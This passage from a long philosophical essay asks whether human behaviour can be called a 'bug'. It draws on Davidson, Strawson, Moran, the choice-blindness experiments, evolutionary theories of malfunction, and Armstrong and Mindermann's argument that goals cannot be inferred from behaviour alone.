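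Maley's sense of computation is easier to test. Suppose an experimenter used an electrode to raise the firing rate of the moth's neurons when no bat was near. If the moth computes in this sense, it should take evasive action, and changing the neurons in ways that don't affect their firing rate should make no difference. If such changes mattered just as much, the moth would fail the test. Brette also asks what makes a firing rate a representation, since a representation can be wrong. If someone plays a bat's cries through a loudspeaker and the moth dives, its neurons have either wrongly represented a bat or correctly represented a loud noise, and the firing rate is the same either way.

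The bug model needs a program in the sense of distinct states and steps. A short list of instructions would support the model if it predicted what a person will do in situations nobody used to write the list, and still predicted correctly when someone changed one of the steps. If predictions improve only as researchers add more detail about the body, the surroundings and the person's history, as they might for a governor on a worn engine, then "program" is the wrong word. Children's subtraction is a promising place to look for such a list, because children learn it as a series of steps, while catching a ball is probably one of the worst places to look.

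## The view that people act for reasons and are not run by programs

Suppose researchers found a short list of steps that predicted how often the woman would go back to her front door each morning. A neighbour who asked her why she went back would still want to know what she was after and what she thought she might find. Many philosophers hold that this is the ordinary way to explain what people do, and that a program, however accurate, does not provide this kind of explanation.

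### One act, two explanations

A man comes home after dark and flips the switch in his hall. We can explain this by describing the mechanism. The darkness changed the activity of cells in his retina, signals passed through his brain to the muscles of his arm, and his finger went down. A programmer might shorten that to a rule, "if dark on entering, press switch". We can also explain it by giving his reason, which is that he wanted to see and believed the switch would turn on the light. The reason shows why pressing the switch seemed sensible to him and how you could stop him. If you tell him the bulb has blown, he'll probably leave the switch alone.

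During a power cut, many people press the light switch even though they know nothing will happen. They have no reason to press it, and the rule explains their behaviour well. So the same finger movement can be an act done for a reason at one time and a fixed response at another, like the shots of the blue-minimizing robot, and nobody could tell which just by watching the movement.

The switch example comes from a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which shaped most of the later debate. In his version the man also alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same action, but the man has a reason for it only when we describe it as turning on the light. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* that for Davidson the main reason for an act always combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", which is any way of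 being in favour of something, from a whim to a sense of duty.

Davidson held that reasons are also causes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people often have many reasons for what they did but acted on only one of them. Suppose a man presses a light switch, and he wants both to see and to make burglars think somebody is at home. Both reasons make pressing the switch sensible. If he pressed it only because he wanted to see, that reason must differ from the other in having caused him to press it.

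Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons cause actions. They thought that a cause requires a general law, which people learn from repeated cases, whereas a person knows his own reason without having studied any cases. Davidson agreed that explaining an act by its reasons needs no law, but he didn't think this ruled out causes. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, yet the hurricane still caused the catastrophe. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) concludes that strict laws cover the events in which beliefs lead to actions, but that these laws don't describe the events in psychological terms.

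If he is right, nobody could write an exact table, like the one for Rescorla's lift, with beliefs and desires as its entries, but somebody might still write one for neurons. A defender of reasons therefore doesn't have to deny that brains have mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has called the causal view the dominant position, though some philosophers still think that a reason explains an act just by showing why it made sense to the agent.

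A desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional, as Davidson came to accept. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause the movement, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose. Davidson concluded that freedom to act can't be defined without the notion of intention. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to turn reasons into program steps, because the rule "if you want it and believe this will bring it about, move" fits the climber as well as the man at the switch.

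The causal view also explains irrational behaviour without bugs. Davidson holds that reasons are causes, but that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person thinks best. On her fourth trip, the woman may judge that she has far better reason to drive to work, yet go back because she wants to feel sure. That is irrational, but she is still acting for a reason.

### Resentment and management

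How we explain people's conduct affects how we treat them. In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson starts from the fact that we care a great deal about the attitudes that other people's actions show towards us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

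If someone hurts your hand and says "I didn't see your hand" or "I was pushed", he asks you to drop your resentment about this injury but otherwise regard him as you did before. If his sister says "he's only a child" or "that's purely compulsive behaviour", she asks you to stop seeing him, at least for now, as someone it makes sense to resent at all. Strawson calls the ordinary attitude one of participation in a relationship, and contrasts it with the "objective attitude", in which we see the other person as something to be managed, cured, trained or avoided. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not gratitude, forgiveness or anger. You can fight with someone you regard this way, but you can't quarrel with him, and you can only pretend to reason with him.

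Suppose a friend cancels dinner at an hour's notice for the fifth time this year. You might tell him you are hurt, and he might apologise, explain that his mother is ill, or point out that you are always late. If you decide instead that cancelling is a bug of his, you won't have that conversation. You'll probably start inviting him only to large parties. This may well be kinder than a row, but you have stopped expecting better of him, and he might mind that more. Calling it a slip is different. If he wrote the wrong date in his diary, you stop being annoyed about this dinner and still expect him at the next.

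Strawson accepts that we sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, whether to escape the strains of a relationship, to help with policy or out of curiosity, though he thinks we can't keep it up for long. The attitude is most apt when someone no longer responds to reasons. The woman's husband might tell her that he watched her lock the door. If that satisfies her, she was open to reasons, and it was too early to call her checking a bug. If she agrees that the door is locked and goes back to check anyway, more argument won't help, and he would do better to look for a therapist. Even then, he need only take the objective attitude to her checking, and can still be cross with her about other things, such as forgetting his birthday.

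*Freedom and Resentment* also describes mixed cases. Parents treat small children partly as people to train and partly as people to blame and thank, and the balance shifts as the children grow up. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary blame, but the aim of the treatment is to make that suspension unnecessary. A therapist who calls a patient's habit a bug is probably suspending blame for the same purpose.

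Most of Strawson's lecture replies to the objection that all behaviour has causes, so the objective attitude is always the accurate one. He points out that we take the objective attitude to a deluded man because he is out of touch with reality and can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because his behaviour has causes. A theory that applies to everybody can't show that everybody is abnormal. Strawson adds that we could hardly give up resentment and gratitude altogether, whatever we came to believe. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) observes that readers often take his central argument to rest on a claim of this kind about human psychology. The argument about abnormality is stronger, since being unable to stop resenting people wouldn't show that resentment is ever fair.

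The same reasoning applies to programs. If neuroscientists showed that every brain runs one, that would be no reason to treat everyone as faulty, though you might treat a friend differently if you found that his behaviour never changes, whatever anyone tells him.

### Deciding and predicting

People can also take the objective attitude to themselves, as when someone blames an unpaid bill on his "procrastination bug". The philosopher Richard Moran has examined what goes wrong here, partly through Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. At the gaming table, the gambler remembers all his earlier resolutions. His record supports the forecast "I'll gamble tonight", but whether he gambles is still up to him. If he treats his resolution as just another fact about himself, and an unreliable guide to what he will do, he has stopped deciding and is only waiting to see what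 he does.

Moran thinks we don't normally learn what we believe or intend by observing ourselves. If somebody asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather. If somebody asks whether you are going to a party, you normally answer by deciding whether to go. You could instead predict whether you'll go from how many parties you went to last year, and the prediction might be more accurate. But it wouldn't commit you to anything, and you would still have to decide.

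In another of Moran's examples, someone settles a question by tossing a coin, then tosses it again "to make sure". The second toss can't confirm the first, because the first settled the question only if he let it. Similarly, another trip to the door can give the woman evidence that it is locked, but it can't settle whether she has checked enough, which is for her to decide.

This view still allows people to take their past behaviour into account. Sartre also criticised the gambler who declares himself completely free, as if he had no past. A gambler who predicts that he will be tempted can decide to give his bank card to his sister before he goes out. The lists of bugs from the rationality workshops can work in the same way, so long as the entries lead to decisions. The "procrastination bug" becomes a problem when someone uses it to explain next month's unpaid bill as well.

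### When people get their reasons wrong

This view assumes that people roughly know why they act, but there is strong evidence that they often don't. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their choices by applying general ideas about what usually causes what, not by observing what happened in their minds. These explanations are right when the general ideas happen to fit.

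In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people were following the shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing.

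They also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked about, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the real hint had helped.

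People also mistakenly credit influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Only some students' version included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read the description predicted that it would add about as much as the others reported. Because the two groups gave similar answers, the readers' explanations probably came from general ideas about sad stories.

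Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that people who had been coached, or interrupted mid-choice, might have done better. Critics soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they were writing about. The studies also couldn't show that any particular shopper was mistaken, because some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway.

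Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), at Lund University in Sweden, avoided that last problem. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

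People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when later reports of noticing something are included. People with unlimited time noticed more switches than people with two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Those who noticed nothing explained a choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people were just afraid to speak up.

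Little was at stake in choosing between strangers' faces. The same group later switched jam and tea that people had just chosen after tasting or smelling them, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) returned to faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* and found that, after a switch, people became more likely to choose the face they had at first rejected, so some of the invented reasons seem to have turned into real preferences.

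### What the mistakes leave standing

Psychologists still take the general lesson seriously. In their research review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn conclude that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they are hiding something from themselves. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues note that nobody had built a programme of experiments on Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it is perhaps the most cited in the recent study of consciousness. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us about.

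Maier's cord experiment gives some support to that complaint. His subjects didn't know what had given them the idea of the pendulum, but they knew they were tying a weight to a cord to make it swing within reach. The hint caused the idea but wasn't their reason for tying the weight. The position of the stockings wasn't anybody's reason for choosing a pair either. The stockings were identical, so when the interviewer asked people for their reasons, they had no good ones to give.

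The face experiments are harder to answer this way because people did give false reasons. But some gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, such as "because she smiled" about a solemn-looking woman. If reasons are causes, as Davidson thought, it is not surprising that people can be wrong about them. Such mistakes suggest that we do not always know our own reasons, but they are not evidence that we have none.

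Some philosophers go further and argue that mistaken reasons presuppose real ones, much as forged banknotes presuppose genuine ones. We can say that a person invented her reason only if we know what it would be for her to have acted on it. That is true but proves little by itself, since there can be false reports of ghosts without any ghosts. The better argument is that experimenters can test reasons by Nisbett and Wilson's method of changing one thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Ordinary plans routinely pass this test. For example, a traveller who says she is leaving at three because her flight is at six will usually leave later if the flight is delayed.

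The woman could try it too. If she says she goes back because she might have left the door unlocked, she could fit a lock that sends a picture of the closed bolt to her phone. If she looks at the picture and drives off, she was probably right about her reason, but if she still walks back, something else is making her do it.

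## Whether evolved behaviour can count as a malfunction

If the woman looks at a picture of the closed bolt on her phone and still walks back to her door, a doctor might wonder whether the mechanism sending her there is working properly. Doctors ask the same question about hearts. Nobody designed the heart, yet a cardiologist can be right that a patient's heart is failing. Many philosophers of biology think that natural selection makes such a diagnosis correct. If so, it might also provide the specification that human behaviour seemed to lack.

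### What makes a heart faulty

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop this theory in the 1980s and 1990s. They held that a trait's function is what natural selection favoured it for doing in the past. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, gives the example of the nose, which helps people breathe and also holds up their glasses. Only the breathing explains why people have noses, so only breathing is a function of the nose. Freckles didn't evolve by natural selection, so they have no function. A trait malfunctions when it can't do what selection favoured earlier copies of it for doing.

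Because the theory bases function on history, a thing can have a function that it seldom performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, since sperm exist today only because some earlier sperm did.

Failing to perform a function isn't always a malfunction. A person in a blindfold can't see, though there is nothing wrong with her eyes, so Garson requires that the cause of the failure lie in the trait itself. He also has to decide how to describe the function. A heart's beating moves blood, which feeds the cells and so keeps the person alive. If an artery bursts in someone's brain, blood stops circulating properly even though the heart still beats normally. Garson follows Neander in judging the heart by its most immediate effect, the beating. The fault is then in the artery, which is where a surgeon should operate.

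Evolutionary history only partly answers Kripke's argument that physical facts don't settle which program a brain runs. It establishes that hearts are for beating and, very plausibly, that fear is for escaping danger. But no ancestor ever had to multiply numbers large enough for multiplying and nultiplying to give different answers, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. Selection therefore gives only a rough specification of what a brain should do, while a programmer usually needs an exact one.

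### Whether a broken heart is still a heart

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argues that nothing can malfunction on this theory. *Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2017) sets out his objection, using the peppered moth as one example, before answering it. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the tree trunks around Manchester where the moths rested. Birds could then easily see the pale moths, and the population went from 99% pale to 99% dark. Selection favoured dark wings rather than wings in general, so a pale wing is a variant that was selected against, not a dark wing that malfunctions.

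Davies treats hearts in the same way. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so only hearts that can pump have the function of pumping. A heart that can't pump is outside that group, like the pale wing, and has no function to fail at. A defender could widen the group to include every variant, but then the pale wing would have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark, which is wrong too.

One reply, which Sullivan-Bissett takes from the philosopher Maarten Franssen, is that selection never required every ancestral heart to work. Hearts spread because of what they contributed on average, so the group that selection favoured always included some defective ones.

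Sullivan-Bissett's own reply is that a heart that pumped for sixty years clearly belonged to the group, and Davies gives no reason why it should drop out the moment it stops. For hearts that were malformed from the start, Sullivan-Bissett proposes that a thing is a heart if it descends in the right way from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, and if its structure falls within the range of a "reasonable attempt" at building one. In Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000, a change in a single gene often leaves a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The heart still pumps, though less well, so it counts as a malfunctioning heart, while a shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not.

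The replies seem good enough for organs. They are harder to apply to minds, because nobody knows what a "reasonable attempt" at a mechanism for feeling sure that a door is locked would look like. Millikan herself later came to think that true malfunction is very rare and that things usually fail because conditions are wrong for them. If that holds for behaviour, most of what people call bugs are closer to working mechanisms in the wrong conditions than to broken ones.

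### Four things that people call bugs

An epileptic seizure is clearly the result of a broken mechanism. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* contrasts seizures and paralysis with coughing, pain and fever, which are just as unwelcome but protect the body. Patients who can't cough are likely to die of pneumonia, and people born unable to feel pain usually die young. Coughing is a defence despite its drawbacks, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fault. Such a defence can be working properly even if most of its responses are false alarms, as with an animal that runs from every rustle in the grass.

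A mismatch occurs when a sound mechanism operates in surroundings that don't suit it. Garson's example is *Daphnia cucullata*, a lake crustacean about three millimetres long. If it grows up near predators, it develops a tough, helmet-shaped head that makes it hard to swallow. The helmet takes extra food to maintain, slows the animal down and is more or less permanent. If an experimenter then removes the predators, the *Daphnia* still has the helmet's disadvantages but no longer benefits from its protection. Garson concludes that nothing has gone wrong inside the animal and that it is "just unlucky". *Rethinking Cognitive Biases* suggests that many human biases are also mismatches, but that the strategies behind them come from flexible cultural learning and not from fixed, evolved modules.

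Other supposed faults are by-products, meaning traits or limits that selection never favoured. Reading is only a few thousand years old, and the brain did not evolve to do it. A child who reads slowly is therefore not failing at anything selection favoured, unless the slowness comes from the failure of an older ability, such as telling speech sounds apart.

The woman's checking could be any of these, and most people who call such behaviour a bug haven't looked at whether it varies with the danger. A sound defence should respond to danger, so if she checks more after a burglary next door and less on holiday in a quiet village, it is probably working. If she checks just as often wherever she is, a broken mechanism becomes more likely, though a habit would look the same.

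The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has spent much of his career on these distinctions. Nesse (2006), in *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders*, lists six reasons why selection leaves people open to illness:

- surroundings change faster than bodies do;
- pathogens evolve too;
- there are limits to what selection can do;
- every design involves trade-offs;
- some traits increase reproduction at the expense of health;
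- useful defences can be painful and costly.

In *Evolutionary psychiatry*, Nesse (2023) thinks psychiatrists often go wrong by treating every symptom as a disease. He calls it "an equally serious mistake" for evolutionary psychiatrists to treat panic disorder, melancholia or schizophrenia as adaptations.

### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, based the best-known definition of mental disorder on selected function. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes his definition, under which a condition is a disorder if and only if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function. Wakefield calls such an inability a "dysfunction". Belonging to the American Nazi Party, one of Garson's examples, may be deviant, but it isn't a disorder unless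 something inside the member has failed. Ordinary stress before a job interview isn't a disorder either, however unpleasant. The definition is attractive to anyone who likes the bug model because it needs no programmer. What counts as a fault depends on what a mechanism was selected to do, and which faults matter depends on people's judgements of harm.

In *Wakefield's harm-based critique* (2024), the philosopher Christopher Boorse objects to the harm requirement because emphysema, type 1 diabetes and hardening of the coronary arteries all begin without symptoms, yet medicine still counts them as diseases. Software engineers would likewise call the fault in the Psion's alarms a bug, although no customer ever reported it.

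The objections to the other part are more serious. Richters and Hinshaw (1999), in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry*, argue that Wakefield overlooks how far experience shapes the mind. They imagine a boy who becomes hostile and aggressive in an abusive home, where this behaviour helps him. He then moves to a kind family and stays just as hostile. Richters and Hinshaw think he has a mental disorder although nothing in him has failed. Garson thinks the boy may be like the *Daphnia* with its useless helmet, and notes that some researchers explain certain anxiety disorders by a contrast between early and adult surroundings. He leaves open whether those researchers are right until there is more evidence.

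Much of this dispute concerns goslings, which become attached to the first large moving thing they meet, nearly always their mother. Wakefield holds that a gosling that meets and follows a porcupine instead has a dysfunction. Garson denies this because the attachment mechanism did its immediate job. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, reports Wakefield's defence that the damage is permanent. A person in space without a spacesuit can't breathe because there is no air, whereas the gosling's development has changed for good.

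Permanence doesn't seem to be enough to make something a malfunction, since the *Daphnia*'s helmet is permanent too. It seems better to say that the gosling has made a mistake without malfunctioning. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that organisms' mistakes are a separate phenomenon, which can be studied without first settling the debate about functions. Wakefield must then either deny that the boy has a disorder or admit that some disorders involve no dysfunction.

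Denying that evolved behaviour can count as a malfunction could have large effects. Syme and Hagen (2019) sort mental disorders by their probable evolutionary origins. One group consists of fairly rare developmental disorders, probably due to genetic variants. Another, widespread group consists of painful but probably adaptive responses to adversity, which they think are likely not disorders. On Wakefield's definition, then, many people now under treatment might have no disorder, although they would still be suffering and might want help.

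### A software fault in a healthy brain

Some defenders of the computer analogy think it explains how a mind can go wrong while its brain is healthy. The philosopher David Papineau imagined two people using the same version of Microsoft Word, one on a PC and one on a Macintosh. Whenever either tries to double-space a highlighted passage, the program deletes it. Both machines' circuits are fine, so the fault is entirely in the software. Papineau and Wakefield conclude that a person could have a real mental disorder without a brain disorder. This would answer critics such as the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who argued that mental illness without brain disease isn't real illness. Wakefield also relied on the comparison in *Addiction and the Concept of Disorder, Part 2*.

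Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, argues that the comparison fails. She first asks when a failure is a fault of a particular thing. She can't fly by flapping her arms, but that is no fault of her arms, because flying was never their function. Likewise, when a bug stops Word from double-spacing, the computer's circuits also fail to double-space, but double-spacing was never their function. The computer's makers built it to run whatever code it was given, and different designers wrote Word to double-space. The fault therefore belongs to the software alone, because hardware and software have separate design histories.

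Mind and brain share a single history of selection, because minds don't reproduce without brains. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, exists partly because fear helped our ancestors escape danger. If a person's fear fails, part of their brain is failing to do what selection favoured it for.

Fagerberg argues that learning cannot stand in for a programmer, because it consists of changes in the brain, and nobody writes the instructions before the brain runs them. She also warns against treating everything learned as a function, since a woman who gave up a lifetime of bad habits would then count as malfunctioning.

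Another of Wakefield's arguments concerns a gosling that becomes attached to a fox, which eventually kills it. He says the gosling's neurons work normally by physiological standards, and the only fault is that the stored image is of the wrong animal. Jurjako asks why a brain fault should never involve what a brain state represents. If part of the gosling's brain has the function of storing an image of its mother, and it stores an image of a fox instead, the brain has failed at that function, whatever the condition of its cells.

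Fagerberg's argument looks right for anything that evolved. If it is, evolution can't supply separate specifications for a mental program and for the brain that runs it, so the distinction between a software bug and a hardware failure doesn't carry over. This doesn't mean that disorders need drugs or surgery, since talking to someone also changes their brain. The argument also doesn't cover skills with a standard outside the learner, such as arithmetic. A child who has learned a wrong way of subtracting may have a brain that is doing everything it evolved to do, but her method still has a bug by the rules of arithmetic.

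### Genes' interests and persons' interests

Natural selection can therefore provide a standard for identifying faults, but a person may not care about that standard. Richard Dawkins made this vivid in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by calling people "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". He called genes replicators, meaning things that get copied, and bodies the vehicles that carry them. Genes don't want anything, and talk of their interests is shorthand for the fact that genes become common if the bodies they build tend to leave more copies of them.

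Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion*, accepts this picture and deliberately uses its harshest terms. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle" because bodies aren't passive. Stanovich agrees that "interactor" is more accurate but keeps "vehicle" to make readers uneasy. He also attacks the comforting idea that genes exist to make copies of *us*. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and by the fifth generation the share is 1/32. Dawkins thought it quite probable that Elizabeth II, a direct descendant of William the Conqueror, carried none of his genes.

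Stanovich argues that what serves the genes can fail the person, because people weren't built for their own benefit. Prospect's *What drives the human* explains his two standards: evolutionary rationality means serving the genes, and instrumental rationality means achieving the person's own goals. They often agree, because a body has to last long enough to raise children. When they conflict, Stanovich sides with the person, and he thinks humans are the only vehicles for genes that can rebel against them. Clark's *The Robot's Rebellion*, a review of Stanovich's book, repeats Steven Pinker's version, that we can tell our genes to go jump in the lake.

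Even the evolutionary standard divides into two, because a trait that selection favoured in the past may not help reproduction now. According to Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), the human appendix evolved to house bacteria that broke down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. That leaves three standards, which lead to different judgements about everyday behaviour.

| | Has a mechanism failed at what past selection favoured? | Does it reduce reproduction now? | Does it defeat the person's own aims? |
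|---|---|---|---|
| Craving for sugar | No. It helped when food was scarce | Probably not much | Yes, for someone trying to lose weight |
| Contraception | No. The pill stops the ovaries releasing eggs, but as a blindfold stops the eyes seeing | Yes, on purpose | Usually not |
| Panic attack | Not if it is an occasional false alarm. Probably yes if attacks keep coming for no reason | Unclear | Nearly always |

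Contraception is the clearest evidence that people don't judge their own behaviour by the number of their descendants. It is the only one of the three examples that certainly reduces reproduction, and hardly anyone would call it a bug. A dieter's craving for sugar works just as it did in her ancestors, so if she calls it a bug, she does so because it interferes with her own plans.

The evolutionary question does matter to patients with panic attacks. Nesse (2022), in *Anxiety disorders in evolutionary perspective*, explains why selection may not have tuned the fear alarm well. Selection, like Marcus's climber, can't go back and start again from a better design. So a doctor can't assume that a panic attack is useful just because fear is. But if the alarm is working properly, the doctor should find out what set it off before suppressing it, as with a cough. Whether to treat the attacks depends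 on the patient, who may want them to stop even if each one is a false alarm from a system that is working normally.

Stanovich's answer works best when a person's aims are clear, as they usually are with panic. The dieter's aims are less clear, because she wants to lose weight and to eat the cake, and both wishes are equally hers. If she eats it, someone has to decide whether she made a mistake or simply preferred cake, and evolutionary history doesn't determine the answer.

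## Whether a mistake can be told apart from a preference

If a dieter eats cake, one friend may say that she failed to keep to her diet, and another that she wanted the cake more than she wanted to lose weight. Both accounts fit everything the friends saw. Calling her choice a bug assumes the first account is right, and it isn't obvious what she could do that would prove the second one wrong.

### Six buyers with the same bids

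Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn what people want, gives the example of a man bidding for chocolate in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The man's best bid is therefore exactly what a bar is worth to him, which is €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. Before each sale the auctioneer calls out an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0. After hearing 60 the man bids €10 more than the bar is worth to him, and after hearing 0 he bids €10 less.

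| Number called out | Bid for milk | Bid for dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The usual diagnosis is anchoring, whether that comes from a fault or, as Lieder and Griffiths think, from stopping an adjustment at a sensible point. But suppose the number doesn't mislead him, and he gets €10 worth of enjoyment from naming a price close to a number he has just heard. He would then make the same four bids without any mistake.

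The bids don't even show which chocolate he prefers. Perhaps dark is worth €40 to him and milk €30, but the auctioneer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour". If the words mislead him into bidding €10 more for the milk and €10 less for the dark, his bids will match the table. Or the words might change how much he enjoys the chocolate, much as a placebo can help a patient who knows it is a placebo, and then he isn't making a mistake about that either. With two explanations of the numbers and three of the words (no effect, a misleading effect and a real pleasure), there are six possible explanations of these bids.

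Another experiment need not persuade a stubborn observer that the man is making a mistake. The auctioneer could offer earplugs, which a man who knew that the numbers misled him would probably accept and a man who enjoyed the numbers would refuse. But if he accepts, the observer can say that he also enjoys wearing earplugs at auctions. This sounds absurd because we already assume a good deal about people, including that they want money and don't have a separate taste for every odd thing they do. Armstrong thinks such assumptions are true, but that nobody could infer them from the bids.

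### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They are interested in machines that learn people's goals by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer. It needs three definitions:

- A *policy* π gives the action that a person would take in every possible situation.
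- A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how well it serves what the person wants.
- A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, limitations and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R together fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do if somebody offered earplugs. The observer could therefore learn nothing new from further experiments. Even so, the following theorem holds.

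*Theorem 1.* For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
Then, in particular, p(R) = π.

So any goal fits the behaviour of the woman at her front door, given a strange enough planner. She might want burglars to come in but be very bad at bringing that about. By the same theorem, any planner that could produce her behaviour will do so under some reward function. This includes a perfectly rational planner, because she may just like trying the handle.

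A helper who has no idea what she wants could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, however he acts on her behalf, she might have goals for which he falls short of the best he could have done by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Most of the planners that satisfy the theorem are ridiculous, and three of the most ridiculous pairs are also very easy to describe.

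| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the goal | 0 for every action | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She always does exactly what she most wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She hates everything she does and always does what she hates most |

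The woman behaves the same way in every row. In the top row she is a behaviour-executor, like Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, and can't make mistakes because she has no goals. In the middle row all her acts are perfect, and in the bottom row they are all as bad as possible.

Any sensible account of her also has a mirror image. Write −p for the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit her, then

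$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the reversed pair fits her equally well. If she seems to want a safe house and to check it too often, she could instead want the opposite of everything she seems to want, and plan backwards.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Any account that fits the woman's behaviour has to yield her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy alone. Each account in the table consists of the policy and a line or two of code, so all three are almost as simple as possible. The reversed account adds only a pair of minus signs to the original. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the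 problem.

A sensible friend's account of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it also has to record which of her acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain that difference, state the size of each person's bias, and separate the bias from how much the person likes chocolate.

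Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that an account separating a person's goals from their methods of pursuing them would be more complex than the alternatives, and this is the weakest part of their argument. Such an account could be long and still be the shortest one available. If a brain really contains something like goals and something like methods for pursuing them, describing the two separately might be the most economical way to generate everything the person does. A similar argument would also threaten physics, where a list of events in order fits all the evidence and explains nothing, yet physicists have found much shorter laws.

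The reversed account is harder to get rid of. It is at most slightly longer than the sensible one, and which of the two comes out shorter can depend on the programming language. (Kripke's sceptic, who said you might be nultiplying, likewise exploited the lack of an agreed measure of simplicity.)

Looking inside the head could help tell a mistake from a preference when behaviour alone is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house that only four tens would beat, and Bob is betting as though he has them. She calls, which means matching his bet and showing her cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will. If Alice ran on readable code, we could check whether it estimated her chances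 from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" stood for cards, and in a brain we would have to work out what the neurons stand for without any labels.

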